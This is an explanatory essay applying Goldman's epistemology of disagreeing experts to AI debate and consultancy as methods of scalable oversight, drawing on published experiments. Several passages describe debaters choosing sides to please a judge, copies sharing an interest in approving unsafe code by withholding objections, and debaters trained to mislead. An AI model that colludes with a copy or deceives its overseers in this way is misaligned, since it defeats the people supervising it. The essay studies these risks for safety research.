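# How a non-expert can judge a debate between two copies of one AI model

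## The problem of two disagreeing experts, and AI debate as a case of it

The novice/2-experts problem is a question in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. If two experts contradict each other on a matter a layperson knows little about, can he justifiably trust one more than the other, and on what basis? The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the problem this form in *Experts* (2001) and listed five kinds of evidence the layperson might use. The worry behind it is much older. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether one man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

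In AI debate, two AI debaters argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less capable judge picks one. Researchers study it as a way for people to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. The judge is in much the same position as Goldman's layperson, except that the two debaters are usually copies of one model. Much of what people ordinarily want to know about an expert, such as where she trained or how often she has been right, is then the same for both debaters.

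### The novice and his two experts

Goldman's novice has no opinions in the field, or none that he trusts enough to use, so he can't judge experts the way they judge one another. A physicist can test a colleague's reliability against her own beliefs about physics, a method the philosopher Philip Kitcher named calibration. Grundmann's *Experts* gives two reasons why laypeople can't do this. They often hold very few beliefs about a specialised field, and those they do hold may be badly wrong, so an expert's agreement with those beliefs is little evidence that the expert is reliable.

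Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. The juror didn't see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good each witness's eyesight is. Goldman asks whether anything similar works for intellectual experts, meaning people with a large body of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply it to new questions. Strictly, the novice faces two *putative* experts, since he can't tell at the outset whether either of them meets that description. It would be enough if he could justifiably give one expert somewhat more credence than the other, even if he didn't accept either view outright.

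A novice cannot decide between two disagreeing experts with a general policy of trusting people. Some philosophers hold that a speaker's bare assertion gives a hearer some reason to believe it, even if the hearer knows nothing about the speaker. But when two experts contradict each other, the novice has such a reason to believe each of them, and he cannot believe both. He has to learn something about the experts, or about what other people think.

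Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, had been more pessimistic about the novice's chances, although his main aim was to defend trust in experts. He argued that a layperson who has no evidence of his own that smoking causes lung cancer can have good reasons to think that medical researchers have good reasons to believe it, and so ought to defer to them. That argument works for a single expert, or for a field that agrees. When experts disagree, Hardwig granted, the layperson has no method for deciding and must either suspend belief or choose on admittedly nonrational grounds. Hardwig did allow the layperson to defer to the better expert if he can rank them, and to refuse to defer to an expert who is lying or has a stake in the outcome.

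In a later paper (1991), Hardwig described knowledge that rests on such trust as blind. Kappel's *Believing on Trust* (2014) takes this to mean that a person's knowledge may depend partly on reasons she doesn't have, but only knows or justifiably believes that others have. Goldman took the word as a threat to justification, because someone who trusts blindly seems to have no rational ground for trusting one speaker over another. He replies that a novice may lack an expert's reasons for her conclusion and still have reasons of a different sort for thinking that the expert's reasons are better than her opponent's. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* makes a related point against Hardwig, that a layperson's good reason to think the expert has good reasons should itself count as evidence.

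Goldman's list covers five places where the novice might find reasons of this sort:

1. The arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rival's. A homeowner listens to two surveyors dispute a crack in his wall.
2. Agreement from other experts. A patient with two conflicting diagnoses asks three more doctors.
3. Appraisals by people competent to assess the experts, formal credentials included. Hardwig's patient, before choosing a cardiologist, asks other physicians in town about the local ones.
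4. The experts' interests and biases. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs: 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors.
5. Track records. A car owner cannot say beforehand which repair will work, but he can see whether the car runs afterwards.

Goldman doesn't claim that the list is complete, and he suspects that track records may be the best of the five sources. Grundmann's later list adds skill in teaching. He also counts bias from an expert's interests against them, but gives very little weight to a lack of bias, because people with no expertise can be honest and impartial too.

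### What a novice can get out of an argument

Suppose one of the surveyors says that the crack is wider than it was last year, and that cracks of this shape come from sinking foundations. The homeowner can check the first statement against old photographs, but he has no way to check the second. Goldman calls a statement exoteric if a novice can check its truth and esoteric if he can't. Some esoteric statements use vocabulary the novice doesn't understand, but he can understand others perfectly well and still be unable to assess them.

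The same statement can move from one class to the other. Goldman's example is a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130. An ordinary person in 2000 could only guess whether the prediction was true, but someone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to check it by looking up.

Goldman thinks that most expert arguments consist largely of esoteric statements, so he distinguishes two ways an argument can justify a listener in believing its conclusion. In direct argumentative justification, the listener believes the conclusion because he has grounds for the premises and sees that they support it. The homeowner would need grounds for the claims about the foundations and the photographs, and would have to see that together they point to subsidence. Novices can seldom do this, especially when a second expert disputes each step.

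In indirect argumentative justification, a listener is justified in believing a conclusion because of how well the speaker argues for it. The homeowner notices that one surveyor rebuts every point the other makes, while her own points go unanswered. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority, which he distinguishes from mere debating skill. Without assessing the foundations himself, the homeowner infers that she probably has the greater expertise, and therefore that her conclusion is probably correct.

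### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Both kinds of justification come in degrees, and so does every other item on Goldman's list. A standard measure is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. (Goldman himself uses it to work out what a second expert's agreement adds when that expert may only be following the first.)

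The listener updates his opinion by multiplying his starting odds by the ratio. Suppose the homeowner thinks each surveyor is equally likely to be right, which is odds of 1 to 1, and that surveyors who are right answer every objection in 40 disputes out of 100, while those who are wrong do so in 10 out of 100. The ratio is 4, so the odds become 4 to 1, and the surveyor who answered every objection has an 80% probability of being right. If the homeowner had started out thinking she was only 20% likely to be right, the same evidence would have raised that to 50%.

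A cue with a ratio of 1 gives the homeowner no reason to change his view, even if it nearly always accompanies the truth. For example, if 90% of surveyors who are right speak confidently, and so do 90% of those who are wrong, a surveyor's confidence doesn't help him judge whether the surveyor is right.

### AI debate and consultancy

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, started from a difficulty in training AI systems. People can teach a system by judging its behaviour, but some answers are too complicated for a person to judge. Their proposal was a game:

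1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The reward is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters asked where the judge should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may have forgotten about the passport and never have heard of the expedited service, but he can weigh each point once a debater has raised it.

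The debaters learn by self-play, in which the model repeatedly debates a copy of itself and is rewarded according to the judge's verdicts. AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at superhuman strength, also learned by self-play. Irving and colleagues observe that a novice who sees one AlphaZero move in Go can't tell whether it is good. But if another copy shows the best countermove and the two play on to the end, even the novice can tell which side has the higher score. The analogy is imperfect because the rules of Go determine the score, while a debate ends with the judge's opinion. The proposal therefore also depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question.

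In the original game, the debaters state their own answers, which may be the same. Most experiments instead assign each debater an answer to defend, regardless of what the model would have answered by itself. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used reading-comprehension questions about short stories. One copy of the model defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. Both had the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted.

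Debate is usually compared with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023. In consultancy, one AI consultant argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. In the standard version, the experimenters assign the consultant the correct answer half of the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. Judges tend to believe the consultant. Arnesen and colleagues' judge, a GPT-4-Turbo model, sided with it in 72% of cases before they retrained the judge. They also ran a stronger version, double consultancy, in which the judge reads one-sided cases for both answers but neither consultant sees the other's case. The difference in judges' accuracy between double consultancy and debate measures what rebuttal contributes.

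Grundmann would class consultancy separately, as the novice/expert problem, in which a layperson has only one supposed expert and must decide whether she is genuine. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people also face this situation every day when they decide whether to accept a chatbot's answer. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), critics have objected to using the version in which the consultant is assigned an answer as a benchmark. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. That choice didn't make its case any more informative in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), where the judges, which were weaker language models, found the consultant equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one.

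In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. The debates had three turns of at most 100 words each. The human judges, who were not experts in the subjects, went from 41.3% accuracy before the debate to 57.6% after it, while accuracy under consultancy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. Random guessing would give 50%. Because the debate judges started well below the consultancy judges, the difference of about nine points between the final scores is probably a fairer guide to the effect of debate than the difference between the changes in accuracy. Beating consultancy is also a weak test, since Carro and colleagues note from earlier work that debate doesn't consistently beat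 a judge who answers unaided when the debaters have no text hidden from the judge.

### What the copies share

What a language model learns in training is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Two copies of a model are two running instances with the same weights. They differ in their context, the text each one receives as input, which consists of the instruction that names its side and the record of the debate as seen from that side. Language models also usually pick each next word partly at random, so even two copies with identical instructions can produce different arguments.

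The nearest human equivalent of a debate between two copies of one model might be a barrister who argues for the claimant in one room and for the defendant in another, with no memory of the first argument when she makes the second. Her degree, years in practice and success rate would be the same for both sides, so a listener who heard both would have to decide who should win from the arguments themselves.

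No published work seems to apply Goldman's whole list to AI debate, so applying it to copies means reasoning from the set-up and using experiments to check particular steps. The first step is to distinguish facts about the model from facts about one side of the debate. A fact about the model is true of both copies, so it cannot favour either. Suppose the model scored 90% on a medical examination last year. The score is the same whichever answer to today's question is correct, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and a judge who starts at even odds stays there. The same examination would help a judge choose between two human doctors if one had scored 90% and the other 60%.

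A fact about the side is true of only one position in the debate and can favour it. For example, one debater's quotation may appear in the source when the other's doesn't, or one debater may leave an objection unanswered. Both debaters have the same weights, so something else must explain the difference. The explanation may be that one answer is true, but it may also be chance, or that the false answer is easier to argue for.

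Facts about the model still matter to the judge because they affect how much weight he should give to a fact about one side. For example, one debater may leave an objection unanswered. If the model is good at finding replies that exist, silence may be four times as likely on the false side as on the true one (these figures are invented), and a judge who started at 50% should become 80% confident that the silent debater is wrong. If the model often misses replies, the ratio might be only 1.5, and his confidence should rise only to 60%. The examination score could help him choose between the two ratios, but it isn't evidence for either debater.

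A fact that singles out one of the answers is a fact about the side, even if it is worded as a fact about the model. "The model usually gets chemistry right" applies equally to both debaters. "Asked without an assigned side, the model answers B" also describes the model, but it picks out one position, so it might be evidence for B. A cue under any of Goldman's five headings supports a side only if it is more likely to appear on the true side than on the false one.

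## Assigned sides and interests: what a debater's statement is worth

A surveyor who tells a homeowner that his house is sinking presumably believes it. If surveyors are right more often than chance, her belief is evidence even before she gives any reasons. Goldman allows that an expert might lie, but his experts mostly hold the views they defend. In most AI debates the judge can't assume that the debaters do, because the experimenters have told each one what to defend.

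### Statements from an assigned side

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a model answers such questions correctly 80% of the time, whichever answer is right. The model will answer A with probability 0.8 if A is true and 0.2 if A is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.2, which is 4, so if the model answers A, a judge who began at even odds should become 80% confident in A, even if the model gives no argument.

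If a coin toss decides which copy defends A, the first copy says A with probability 0.5 if A is true and 0.5 if A is false, so the ratio of these probabilities is 1. It would still be 1 if the model were right 99% of the time, because the model's accuracy doesn't affect which side the copy is assigned. The judge also learns nothing from the fact that one copy supports A, since the rules guarantee that one will.

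Goldman reaches a similar result for a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A follower agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so the follower's agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word. Goldman calls such a follower a non-discriminating reflector, meaning someone who is as likely to share another person's opinion when it is false as when it is true. The description also fits a debater that repeats its instructions, though Goldman wasn't thinking of assigned sides.

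All this depends on assigning sides without regard to which answer is correct. Kenton and colleagues note in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that one version of an earlier debate experiment always put the correct answer first. A judge who knew that could have scored 100% without reading the debates. Kenton and colleagues randomised the order instead.

### Open debate

Kenton and colleagues also introduced a variant called open debate. One debater, the protagonist, defends the answer the model would give, and the other, the antagonist, must defend the opposite answer. If the model is right 80% of the time, the protagonist's statement has a ratio of 4. The antagonist's statement has a ratio of 1, because the antagonist would have opposed whichever answer the protagonist chose.

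A judge who treats the two debaters as ordinary disagreeing experts will therefore ignore evidence. If two human experts are each right 80% of the time and formed their views independently, their opinions cancel out when they disagree, because one favors A by 4 to 1 and the other favors B by 4 to 1. In open debate the judge has only one opinion to weigh, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 until the arguments change them.

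In the 2024 experiments the debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers took existing debates with assigned sides, asked the model each question directly, and labelled whichever debater happened to be defending the model's answer as the protagonist. The protagonist's answer was right on 88% of the questions where the debaters had a text hidden from the judge, 84% of written questions with no hidden text, and 71% of questions that included images. If the model's errors were symmetrical, those figures give ratios of about 7, 5 and 2.5. A more accurate model's choice would be stronger evidence. But the judges could not use these ratios, because nobody told them which debater was the protagonist.

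The judges could still respond to the antagonist's arguments. When the model's own answer was wrong, they did much better in open debate than in open consultancy, where the adviser makes its case unopposed, though they did slightly worse when it was right. So an antagonist's objections can be valuable even when its bare statement is worthless. A judge who knew which debater was the protagonist would have to weigh those objections against the fact that the model had chosen the protagonist's answer. On the hidden-text questions, the judge should reject that answer only if the arguments counted against it by more than about 7 to 1.

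### Open consultancy

In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed using an adviser without an opponent. During training, the adviser picks an answer and writes a justification for it. A non-expert then estimates how likely the answer is to be correct, and that estimate is the adviser's reward. After training, the user asks the adviser to pick a side and takes its choice as the final answer.

An adviser trained in this way picks the answer it expects to be easier to defend, which may not be the one it believes. Roger argues that if the adviser knows how convincing its best case for each answer would be, it will pick the correct answer if and only if the case for that answer is more convincing. If that is true for 80% of questions, the adviser's choice has a ratio of 4 (80% to 20%), even if the model knows the right answer to all of them. When the two cases are equally convincing, an adviser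 trying to mislead the user can pick the wrong answer every time, whereas random assignment would give it the correct answer half the time.

Some evidence suggests that models choose sides to suit the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, recorded four models' opinions on moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They then asked each model which side it would prefer to defend before a judge whose described character clashed with its opinion, for example a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge would like, but rarely switched when they were given no description of the judge. Nobody had trained these models to win debates, but telling them to persuade the judge was enough to weaken the link between the side a model chose and its earlier answer.

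Roger himself doesn't expect open consultancy to catch a model's mistakes. In a comment on *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, he describes it as a way to find out what a model believes, and he leaves open whether an adviser trained to be convincing would learn to argue for its beliefs.

Roger thinks open consultancy can beat debate if the judge is erratic. In his model, the true answer is slightly easier to defend on average, but the judge's reaction to any particular argument varies a lot, in ways the adviser can't predict. The adviser then does best by always arguing for the true answer. In a debate, the judge reacts erratically to both sides, so if the truth's average advantage is a fifth of the standard deviation of those reactions, the true side wins only about 56% of the time. The model assumes that an argument is equally convincing with or without a rival argument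 beside it. A reader who replied to *Open consultancy* disputed this assumption. The reader could produce a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either by itself, but comparing the two exposes the bad one. Roger conceded that debate would probably work better for very capable AIs, though he thought it unclear on which tasks this would start to matter.

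Training can also fail if the non-expert learns that the adviser usually chooses correctly, because he may then trust it whatever it writes. The adviser would get the maximum reward every time, so training would stop improving it. Roger proposes that the non-expert ignore the choice during training and score each justification as if someone had picked the side at random.

Researchers who assign sides in their experiments have a similar reason. In a reply to Roger, one of them imagined a model that is right 90% of the time. A judge could always defer to it and score 90% without supervising anything, so his score would be a poor measure of the arguments' value. Assigning sides so that he starts at 50% makes any effect of the arguments easier to detect. The same researcher suggested that, in practice, people might focus their supervision on the cases where the model errs, which would push the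 starting odds back towards even.

### A critic who may agree

The second copy's statement can also be evidence if it is free to endorse the first copy's answer. Suppose the first copy answers A, which puts the odds that A is correct at 4 to 1, and the second copy then says whether it agrees. Because the copies tend to make the same mistakes, suppose also that the second copy agrees with 90% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones. Its agreement is then 1.5 times as likely if A is correct, which raises the odds only to 6 to 1. It disagrees with 10% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones, so its disagreement is 4 times as likely if A is incorrect, which brings the odds back to even. With these invented figures, the second copy's disagreement is considerably stronger evidence than its agreement.

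The fact that a critic objects to a solution is evidence against it only if the critic gains nothing by disagreeing. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one player writes a solution, the other writes a critique, and the first writes a rebuttal. If the critic earned a reward only when the judge rejected the solution, it would object to good and bad solutions alike, and the judge would have to assess whether the objection was correct.

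Kenton and colleagues suggested a further variant in which both debaters choose freely and may choose the same answer. Two copies of one model would presumably agree on most questions. When they agreed on a wrong answer, the judge would hear no case against it, though that is when he most needs one.

### Whether a model's belief shows in its arguments

When a debater is assigned a side, its statement doesn't reveal what the model believes, but the quality of its arguments might. If a model argues better for what it believes, and its beliefs are mostly true, the judge could benefit without learning the model's own answer.

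Carro and colleagues tested the first part of this in the 2025 experiments. They asked each of the four models every question five times and took its most common answer as its belief. One question was whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. From 300 questions they kept the 145 on which every model's answer stayed the same under paraphrasing. The four models, which were different systems rather than copies of one model, then debated one another on both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four were more persuasive when they defended what they believed.

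This result is less secure than it sounds. When the researchers repeated a question with different debaters and the order of the arguments reversed, the judge still chose the same side about 85% of the time on average. They took this as a sign that the judge's prior opinions mattered a great deal. If the judge shared many of the debaters' moral opinions, a debater defending its belief would often have been arguing for what the judge already believed. A second test also suggests that better arguments don't explain the result. GPT-5-chat compared arguments that one model had written for and against its own belief, and rated those against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The researchers suggest this may be because lying takes more effort and produces more elaborate stories, but that finding comes from humans, and they doubt how far it applies to language models.

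Whatever the cause, the experiment can't show what happens when the model's belief is false, because the questions had no agreed correct answers. Two copies of a model share its beliefs, so when the model is wrong, the copy defending the truth argues against its own belief. Suppose the copy on the believed side wins 60% of debates, regardless of the truth, and the model is right 80% of the time. The true side then wins 56% of debates overall (0.8 × 0.6 plus 0.2 × 0.4), but only 40% of those where the model is mistaken. The judge would do much better to ask the model what it thinks, since its belief is right 80% of the time.

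The open-debate results are consistent with this, since judges were less accurate when the model's own answer was wrong. But they don't establish it, because a question the model gets wrong is probably hard for the judge too. Kenton and colleagues also note that developers had trained the debaters to be honest, among other things, which may have handicapped whichever copy had to defend a wrong answer. Training a model to win debates could remove that handicap and make it harder for the judge to tell which answer is right.

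### Interests that both debaters have

An expert who has something to gain from a conclusion is a less reliable guide to it. Goldman gives the example of a witness whom defence lawyers regularly hire for a certain kind of lawsuit. Even if she doesn't lie, her honest opinion may be influenced by the fact that her future work depends on giving strong testimony. If a novice has excellent evidence of such a bias in one expert, no such evidence about her rival, and nothing else to go on, he is justified in trusting the rival more.

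Goldman's cancer-drug figures (38% unfavourable conclusions with nonprofit sponsors, 5% with company sponsors) can illustrate how much an interest might weaken a statement as evidence. Suppose that 38 drugs in every 100 deserve an unfavourable conclusion, and that company-sponsored studies err only in the sponsor's favour. Those studies would then reach unfavourable conclusions about 5 of the 38 bad drugs, and favourable conclusions about the other 33 and all 62 good ones. A favourable conclusion would have probability 1 for a good drug and about 0.87 for a bad one, making it only 1.15 times as likely if the drug is good. An unfavourable conclusion would show that the drug was bad, because good drugs never receive one under these assumptions. The assumptions are crude. Companies may, for instance, sponsor studies of drugs that already look promising, which would explain some of the gap without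 any bias.

Goldman's cue works only if one expert's interests are more compromising than the other's, and he notes that often both experts' interests compromise them. A zero-sum reward guarantees this, because the copy defending A gains as much from a verdict for A as its opponent gains from a verdict for B. Two human advocates might still differ in how ready they are to mislead, but the copies have the same weights and so, presumably, the same readiness. Instructions can create the same symmetry without a training reward. In their 2025 experiments, Carro and colleagues told both debaters that winning was the primary objective. The judge therefore has good reason to distrust both copies equally.

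Even when both debaters have equal stakes, the debate can favor one answer. Suppose a model was trained on thousands of documents that repeat a popular misconception. The copy that defends the misconception can argue for it fluently, while its opponent has to piece a case together. The judge can't use this difference to tell which debater is right, because he would see the same difference if the popular view were correct.

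Goldman worries about a similar bias that runs through a whole discipline, because a novice who seeks a second opinion will get the same bias again. A field that excludes certain viewpoints may fail to gather some of the relevant evidence or to see its importance, and a research community that competes for funding may exaggerate how strong its evidence is. When the debaters are copies, both already have the same bias, and no one from a rival discipline is there to object. Exaggeration may do less harm here than in Goldman's case, since each copy has a reason to expose the other's exaggerations. Missing evidence is worse, because neither copy can cite a study that the model never learned about.

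The copies may also share an interest in the verdict, because a zero-sum reward makes them compete only for the score. If the question is whether some code that the model wrote is safe to run, both copies might favour the answer yes, and the one defending no could withhold its best objection. Roger counts this among the weaknesses of debate. He thinks training would eventually correct a debater that argued badly on purpose, but perhaps too late if a few wrong verdicts were enough to cause a catastrophe. Training can also only reinforce good arguments that the model has tried.

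### Concessions

When a debater concedes a damaging point, the concession is more credible because it goes against the debater's interest, as when a company-sponsored study reports against its sponsor. In Irving and colleagues' holiday example, the debater for Bali answers an objection about a passport delay without denying the delay. The judge can reasonably take this as settled, because a debater trying to win would have disputed the delay if it could.

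A concession is evidence for a point only if the model grants points it believes more readily than points it doesn't. Suppose it grants a quarter of the damaging points that it believes and none of the others, and that its beliefs about such points are right 80% of the time. It will grant a true point with probability 0.2 (0.8 × 0.25) and a false one with probability 0.05 (0.2 × 0.25). It is therefore four times as likely to grant a true point as a false one, the same ratio the judge would get by asking the model about the point directly. The debater's reluctance makes the concession sincere, but it doesn't make the model better informed. The two debaters' agreement doesn't help either, because they are copies and probably share any mistake the model makes about the point.

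Some concessions aren't against the debater's interest. The debater may concede a trivial point to appear fair-minded, or a true one that doesn't hurt its case. The passport delay stops counting against Bali once the judge hears about the expedited service. He can therefore be sure of the delay and still be undecided about the holiday.

Experimenters often forbid debaters to concede. In the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, the instructions barred debaters from conceding or abandoning their side. Under such a rule, a debater's refusal to give way is no evidence that its case is strong. In their 2026 experiments with copies of Claude Opus 4.5, Carro and colleagues also required each debater to keep to a general view that fitted its assigned claim. They feared that two models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift into arguing the same position in different words. In one debate,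 about American policy in the 1970s, the copy with the false claim had to argue as if supersonic aircraft had never existed. The rule kept the two sides apart, but if the copies had drifted together, their agreement might have shown the judge what the model believed.

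## Checking the arguments step by step

A judge who can look up how long it takes to get a passport doesn't need a debater to concede the point. Once he has checked a premise and seen that it supports the conclusion, it no longer matters which debater raised it or what that debater stood to gain. Goldman calls this direct argumentative justification and thinks novices can seldom get it from two experts who disagree. AI debate is meant to make it possible by narrowing the dispute to one step that the judge can check.

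### Why novices rarely manage it

A non-expert can't verify most of an expert's premises, even if he understands them. A homeowner, for example, understands the claim that the clay under his street shrinks in dry summers, but he doesn't know whether it's true.

Even if the homeowner could check every premise, he would still have to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion, and Goldman thinks novices are badly placed to do this. One surveyor may think shrinking clay and a diagonal crack make subsidence almost certain, while the other thinks half the houses of that age have such cracks. The homeowner also doesn't know what else might undermine either argument, or how a surveyor would reply.

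An opponent helps with the last difficulty, because she has a reason to mention whatever undermines her rival's case. But most of her objections also require expertise, so the homeowner ends up with more statements he can't assess. In AI debate, the debaters are supposed to keep breaking the disputed point into smaller pieces and arguing about those until the judge can settle it.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

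Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large change to a piece of software. One debater has written the code and the other reviews it. The question is whether the code works, and the judge has no time to read it all. The debate might go like this:

1. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input.
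2. The author traces the function line by line on that input and argues that the value is right.
3. The reviewer disputes a single line of the trace, which calls a function from a software library, and claims that the library function doesn't do what the author says.
4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a version of the library that doesn't match the documentation.

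The judge can now look up which version the production system runs. The original question was esoteric for him, but this one is exoteric.

If the reviewer is right about the version, and the library function does behave differently there, the judge can follow a short chain of reasons from the version number to the wrong output, which gives him direct justification for rejecting the code. If the reviewer is wrong, the judge has learned only that one objection fails. To accept the code, he must also infer that the reviewer would have raised a better objection if there had been one. The rules in Irving and colleagues' proposal support this inference, because one flaw is enough to win and a debater who switches to a new line of argument loses. A good reviewer should therefore begin with its best objection. But by Goldman's definitions, the judge's justification for accepting the code is partly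 indirect, because it depends on how good the reviewer is at finding flaws.

A judge can also look for flaws without an opponent. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a conference organiser wants to know whether an AI's schedule contains conflicts, so he checks one of its requirements at random. If the schedule breaks one of 200 requirements, he has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the conflict. An opponent could take him straight to it, but only if it knew where the conflict was. The random check gives him the same chance however the AI behaves.

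### The analogy with complexity theory

Irving and colleagues supported their proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory different problems require. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time. If the question doubles in length, such a program might take four or eight times as many steps, whereas the time for an exhaustive search can double with each digit added to the question.

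The class of questions that this judge can answer alone is called P. If one adviser can give it a proposed solution to check, the class grows to NP. Checking a completed sudoku, for example, is much easier than solving one. If two debaters take turns, and the number of turns can also grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class becomes PSPACE, which contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe, but haven't proved, that PSPACE contains much harder problems than NP.

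The reason is that a debate has the same logical form as a PSPACE problem. Call the debaters Alice and Bob, as Irving and colleagues do. Alice can force a win if she has an opening move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further move, and so on until the judge finds in her favour. In symbols:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here q is the question, the x's are the moves and H is the judge's verdict. Every problem in PSPACE can take this form, so for each one there is a polynomial-time judge who gets the right answer if both debaters play optimally.

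One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice says there are seven.

1. Alice says that four of them are below 8 and three are between 8 and 15. Bob disputes the count for 8 to 15.
2. Alice says that two are between 8 and 11 and one is between 12 and 15. Bob disputes 8 to 11.
3. Alice says that one is in the pair 8 and 9, and one in the pair 10 and 11. Bob disputes 8 and 9.
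4. Alice says that 9 is prime. The judge divides 9 by 3 and finds against her.

The judge only had to check that Alice's numbers added up and test one number at the end. Each doubling of the range adds one round, so a debate about the first million numbers would take about 20 rounds. If Alice had told the truth, Bob could not have won, because any series of challenges would have ended at a number she was right about.

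The theorem guarantees that a suitable judge exists for each problem, but this judge is a program that follows its rules exactly and has no prior opinions. Human judges may reject a sound argument because they already believe the opposite. They may also have to assess steps in a subject they don't know, or follow a debate too long to remember. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether people judge well enough.

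Small errors also accumulate. If a person has a 0.99 probability of carrying out each of 20 checks correctly, and his errors are independent, he has about an 82% chance of making no mistakes. But one large check may be less reliable than several small ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives an example in which five small randomised checks of a matrix multiplication meet a set standard of reliability, while redoing the multiplication with the same total effort doesn't. This result depends on assumed figures for how demanding each task is. The same paper describes earlier experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

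### Why copying leaves this cue intact

A judge who divides 9 by 3 gets the same result whichever debater suggested it. If a coin toss decided which copy had to say that 9 isn't prime, the copy's statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it isn't evidence by itself, but the division still shows that the statement is true. Direct justification, as Goldman defines it, doesn't depend on who is speaking, though he wasn't writing about copies.

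An advantage of using two copies is that they have the same weights, so neither is the stronger model. Irving and colleagues want the debaters to be about equally capable, because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute.

A judge who checks an argument step by step can still miss an error in a step that neither debater disputes. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who has to settle a point in category theory, a branch of mathematics he has never studied. The debaters agree on three premises but disagree about a fourth statement. The judge can see that the fourth follows from the other three without knowing what the words mean. But he has accepted those three only because the debaters agree on them, and copies of one model may well agree on something false.

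The software debate could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the model learned from an outdated manual that a certain function rounds up, when it now rounds down. The author relies on this, and the reviewer, which has the same false belief, disputes the library version instead. The judge checks the version correctly and approves code with a bug. Asking a separate copy about the overlooked step might not help, since that copy learned from the same manual.

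An opponent with the same weights may still find flaws that the author missed, because it has a different task. How often this happens has to be measured by experiment.

### Judges who could not see the text

One way to test debate is to give the debaters information that the judge doesn't have. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used difficult questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters, mostly members of New York University's debate team, could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could therefore rely on the wording of a quotation, but had to work out its meaning without having read the story.

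Judges of debates between humans were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in standard consultancies with a human adviser. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which is not a significant difference. These debates were between two copies of one model, but GPT-4 in 2023 was a poor debater. It quoted much less than the humans did, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right in 87% of consultancies where GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of those where it argued for the right one. Human advisers arguing for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time.

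In 52% of the human consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge failed to extract the crucial evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent arguing for the right answer could have presented that evidence without being asked. But in 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence.

Judges must have based their verdicts on more than quotations. The human debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, and consultants quoted more per round than debaters did. Michael and colleagues suggest that a debater's claim becomes more credible when the opponent can't refute it, so debaters have less need to quote. If so, judges relied partly on the direct justification for a claim and partly on the opponent's failure to refute it.

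These experiments can't show whether debate helps a judge who has all the evidence but is less able to use it. That situation is closer to the problem of supervising a more capable AI system.

### Judges who could see everything

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied this harder case with AI judges. One copy of a model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. Another copy, the critic, chose whether to agree or disagree. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the judge heard only the proposer.

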